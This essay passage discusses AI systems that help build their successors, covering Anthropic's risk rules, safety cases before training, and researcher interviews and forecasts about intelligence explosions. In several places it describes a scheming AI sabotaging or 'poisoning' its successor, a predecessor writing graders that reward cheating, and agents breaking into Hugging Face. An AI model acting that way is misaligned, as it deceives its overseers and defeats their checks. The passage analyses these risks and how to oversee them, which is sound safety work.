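Anthropic's pace increased around October 2025, and METR published its estimate of the increase in November 2026. By then, the models that contributed to the speed-up had helped build others. Records of who designed and checked each model's training would give an earlier warning and reflect the danger more directly than estimates of pace.

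### The four routes under these rules

Developers' rules best cover the case where the AI that builds the next system is itself scheming. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which covers models that could carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't do this, but it promises only to describe its own models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk.

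In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

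The rules also cover the risk that an AI obediently builds a more dangerous system for someone who intends to misuse it. Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models, and the logs Anthropic has promised to keep would cover the behaviour of staff as well as AI. But Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer give final approval to each Risk Report. The board and an independent trust receive the report afterwards, so they would have to notice anything the chief executive had left out.

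An AI searching the logs might catch a predecessor that games the tests, if the predecessor wrote a grader that rewarded cheating and the AI recognised the fault. Anthropic's alignment tests might also catch the successor's bad habits. Both checks are weaker if the same model, or a closely related one, does the checking.

An honest mistake is the hardest to catch, because a reviewer reading the log would see a model doing its job and reporting its results truthfully. Anthropic's warnings about unreliable evidence concern manipulation, so they don't cover a shared wrong assumption. Outside reviewers are probably the best protection. METR found the miscounted survey answer in the February report, a small and apparently innocent error that Anthropic's own review had missed.

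Such reviewers need some independence. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but the companies it studies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic normally decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, although the trust can ask for a review at any time.

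Timing is a problem for every route. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can keep working on its successor during that time.

### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Requiring one before training would place the check before the successor exists, which none of the speed thresholds does.

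Nobody can test a model before training it, so the case would have to rest on smaller trial runs, the behaviour of earlier models and the training plan, including who wrote the exercises and graders. Small runs may not reveal a fault that appears only in a much more capable model. A developer could partly deal with this by pausing at set points during training to test the unfinished model and update the case.

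An early safety case could help with all four routes if people examined the training plan closely enough to find a hidden loyalty or a grader that rewards cheating. It would help much less if the predecessor had also written the safety case. The company would then need reviewers who could reject the plan and who had enough time to read it before training was due to start.

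## What AI researchers and forecasters believe

AI researchers may say more than their companies do in official safety rules, especially if they can speak anonymously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews with 25 researchers, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

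### Twenty-five interviews

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts or other participants' suggestions. Seven of the 25 worked at a leading AI company and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The paper appeared in March 2026.

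Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research and whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion, which they defined as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process needs no people. They also asked what companies would do with such systems, how the risks compared with other AI risks, and what might reduce them.

They defined automation as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, a much looser definition than the one for an intelligence explosion. Today's coding agents arguably do that already, so a participant who called automation a grave risk may not have been thinking of AI that works alone.

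The counts below come from the paper and from *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field's August 2026 account of the interviews.

| View | Participants |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 of 25 |
| AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it | 17 of 25 |
| Some doubt about explosive growth | 16 of 25 |
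| Current trends will continue until AI matches human AI researchers | 12 of 21 with a clear view |
| Companies will keep models that can do AI research to themselves | 10 of 20 with a clear view |
| Recursive self-improvement won't happen | 2 of 25 |

At least 11 of the 25 participants must have both ranked the risk among the gravest and doubted that growth would be explosive, since 20 held one view and 16 the other. The two views are compatible because even a steady speed-up leaves everyone less time to react. One scientist at a leading company objected to the idea that self-improvement will suddenly start working one day, and expected gradual change that people could observe.

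Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. The later test by Kirgis and colleagues fits this distinction well, because its agents did all the engineering for two research projects but answered neither project's question.

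These numbers are less reliable than they look. Field developed the categories alone, Claude sorted the answers for the paper's charts, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. According to the paper's summary, 17 of 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, but the detailed results give 10 of 20 for a very similar question.

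The sample is also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Many participants had already written about the subject or knew someone who cared about it, and 157 of those invited didn't take part. Depending on their views, the share of everyone invited who ranks the risk so highly could be anywhere from 11% to 97%. Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus, and the interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for measuring how many researchers agree.

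### Laboratory staff and academics

Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

Every participant who worked at a leading company said that colleagues regularly discussed self-improvement, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised worries about it themselves. A participant said that bringing up an intelligence explosion in universities risks getting you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China said that people there consider the idea far off, and that Chinese AI companies care more about applications and making money.

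In his August account, Field reports three explanations participants gave for the divide. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see unreleased models exceed expectations. And the companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

The second explanation is a reason to trust laboratory staff more than academics, and the other two are reasons to trust them less. The four people who had left a company might help show which explanation is right, since they have seen the progress from inside and their salaries no longer depend on it. But their views of the path ahead were mixed, four people are too few to support a conclusion, and some may still own shares in their old employer.

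Nearly all the participants accept that AI can help improve AI. Field is right that they mostly disagree about whether the improvements build on one another fast enough to run away. He slightly overstates the agreement when he writes that they don't disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, since two of them dismissed it.

Some participants made testable forecasts. One laboratory researcher assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would keep doubling about every four months, and estimated that it would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, which would be around spring 2027. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field, but still expected AI to find, within a year or two, ways to make pre-training significantly more efficient. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a step in that direction, but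 surely a smaller gain than the student meant.

### Surveys and a workshop

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 people, but asked only some of them about an intelligence explosion. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely.

The question was about the argument that, if AI did most research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. This meant progress in all technology, which could stay slow even if AI software improved quickly, because factories and clinical trials take time. Someone could also find the argument convincing and still expect AI to need another 50 years before it did most research. The result therefore shows that the idea wasn't a fringe one among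 machine-learning researchers in 2023, but it is weak evidence of when they expected such an acceleration, or whether they expected one at all.

A similar split appeared at CSET's July 2025 workshop, which led to *When AI Builds AI*. Some observers saw the use of AI in research as an early sign of full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

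### The September 2026 paper

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take a firmer position in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper, published on 28 September, has 22 signatories, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

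They don't think an intelligence explosion has begun, because they judge that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed to trigger one. But they say gains from the newest systems are "likely approaching that threshold". They base this on a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which depends on a number that nobody outside the laboratories can measure well.

Some company leaders had gone further in August. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that they believed the singularity, the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, had arrived. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, since AI can speed up AI research, as METR later found at Anthropic, without setting off an intelligence explosion.

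The best-known forecast in the September paper is that by mid-2028, AI will be able to automate AI research projects that last months. Chan and colleagues base it on "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends". This would fall short of full automation, since people might still choose the projects, but they say full automation within the next few years is also a possibility to take seriously. The forecast is close to OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 and Clark's forecast for the end of that year, but OpenAI's Pachocki and Clark both signed the paper, so the three dates provide little support for one another.

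Chan and colleagues' case for an explosion starts from the number of researchers. They estimate that if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. They then cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the returns to research, r, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

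That calculation is very sensitive to r. In the basic growth equation with α = 0.6, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 33 doublings of software efficiency if r is 1.2, but after only about 12 if r is 1.9.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the evidence. The evidence that research would overcome diminishing returns comes from limited data and simplified models. They find the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent an explosion. There are no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate, and there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress. They describe a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence, which is a much weaker claim than that the evidence makes one likely.

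They also doubt some of the consequences. AI could surpass people at mathematics and hacking long before it surpassed them at everything, which would give society more time. Even AI that was better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. It could also speed up safety research along with the dangers.

Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. They add that even if the systems have no bad intentions, people lose the chances and the expertise to find and fix mistakes as they take less part in the research.

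### Insiders who ask for limits

By 11 August 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. According to Field, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. They warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of that work. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

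A letter doesn't show how many people disagree with it, since they don't sign it. An employee also takes little risk by signing once the chief executive has. Still, it is unusual for so many people in an industry to ask for a way to slow down their own product.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the case on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and proposed placing outside evaluators within the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The other two require rivals to take part, and the reasoning resembles that of a player in Conitzer's Stag Hunt who would hold back if the others did.

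Commercial interest could explain some of this. Saying that its models will soon do the work of top scientists helps a company raise money, and rules on the pace of development might suit a company that is already ahead. The September paper has similar ties. Stan notes that Dawn Song, one of its authors, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and Jeff Clune, another author, co-founded a company that builds self-improving AI. But the letter and the paper also go against commercial interest, because both invite governments to interfere with very profitable work. And Hinton and Bengio, who hold university posts, reach much the same conclusion as the company scientists.

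Paul Christiano, who described two slow disasters in *What Failure Looks Like*, long expected AI to take off gradually and to be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He announced this as he joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. This is one person's judgement, but a change of mind can be more informative than another warning from someone who has always been worried.

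### How much weight to give them

All of these opinions predate METR's November findings, and the interviews and the CSET workshop also predate October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up. Nobody has asked the same people again. Some of the sceptics might now answer differently, and so might a believer who expected a more dramatic acceleration by this point.

The opinions also rest on much of the same evidence. Interviewees repeatedly cited METR's chart of task lengths. Chan and colleagues draw on Anthropic's figures, and two of the group, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already published models of an intelligence explosion. The 25 interviews and 22 signatures therefore represent far fewer than 47 independent judgements. If the trend in task lengths turned out to be misleading, many of these people would be wrong for the same reason.

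Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The academics in the interviews remember decades of similar promises. Laboratory staff remember people underestimating progress, and one said that the arguments made against rapid progress two and four years earlier "just turned out to be false". *AI 2027* moved a central date by a year and a half within months of publication. Given this record, a forecast of mid-2028 could easily be wrong by several years in either direction.

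People who work at AI companies are most credible about what they can see, such as how good the unreleased models are and what their employers plan to do with them. Their prediction that companies would keep powerful research models to themselves already looks sound, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly copies of an internal model. They have no such advantage in predicting whether improvements will compound for years, because nobody has seen that happen.

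The interviewers also did not ask whether the first catastrophe would come from an AI that builds another. Interviewees most often worried that faster research would speed up every other danger, from cyberattacks to biological weapons. That would be a serious problem even if every successor AI had the goals its developers intended.
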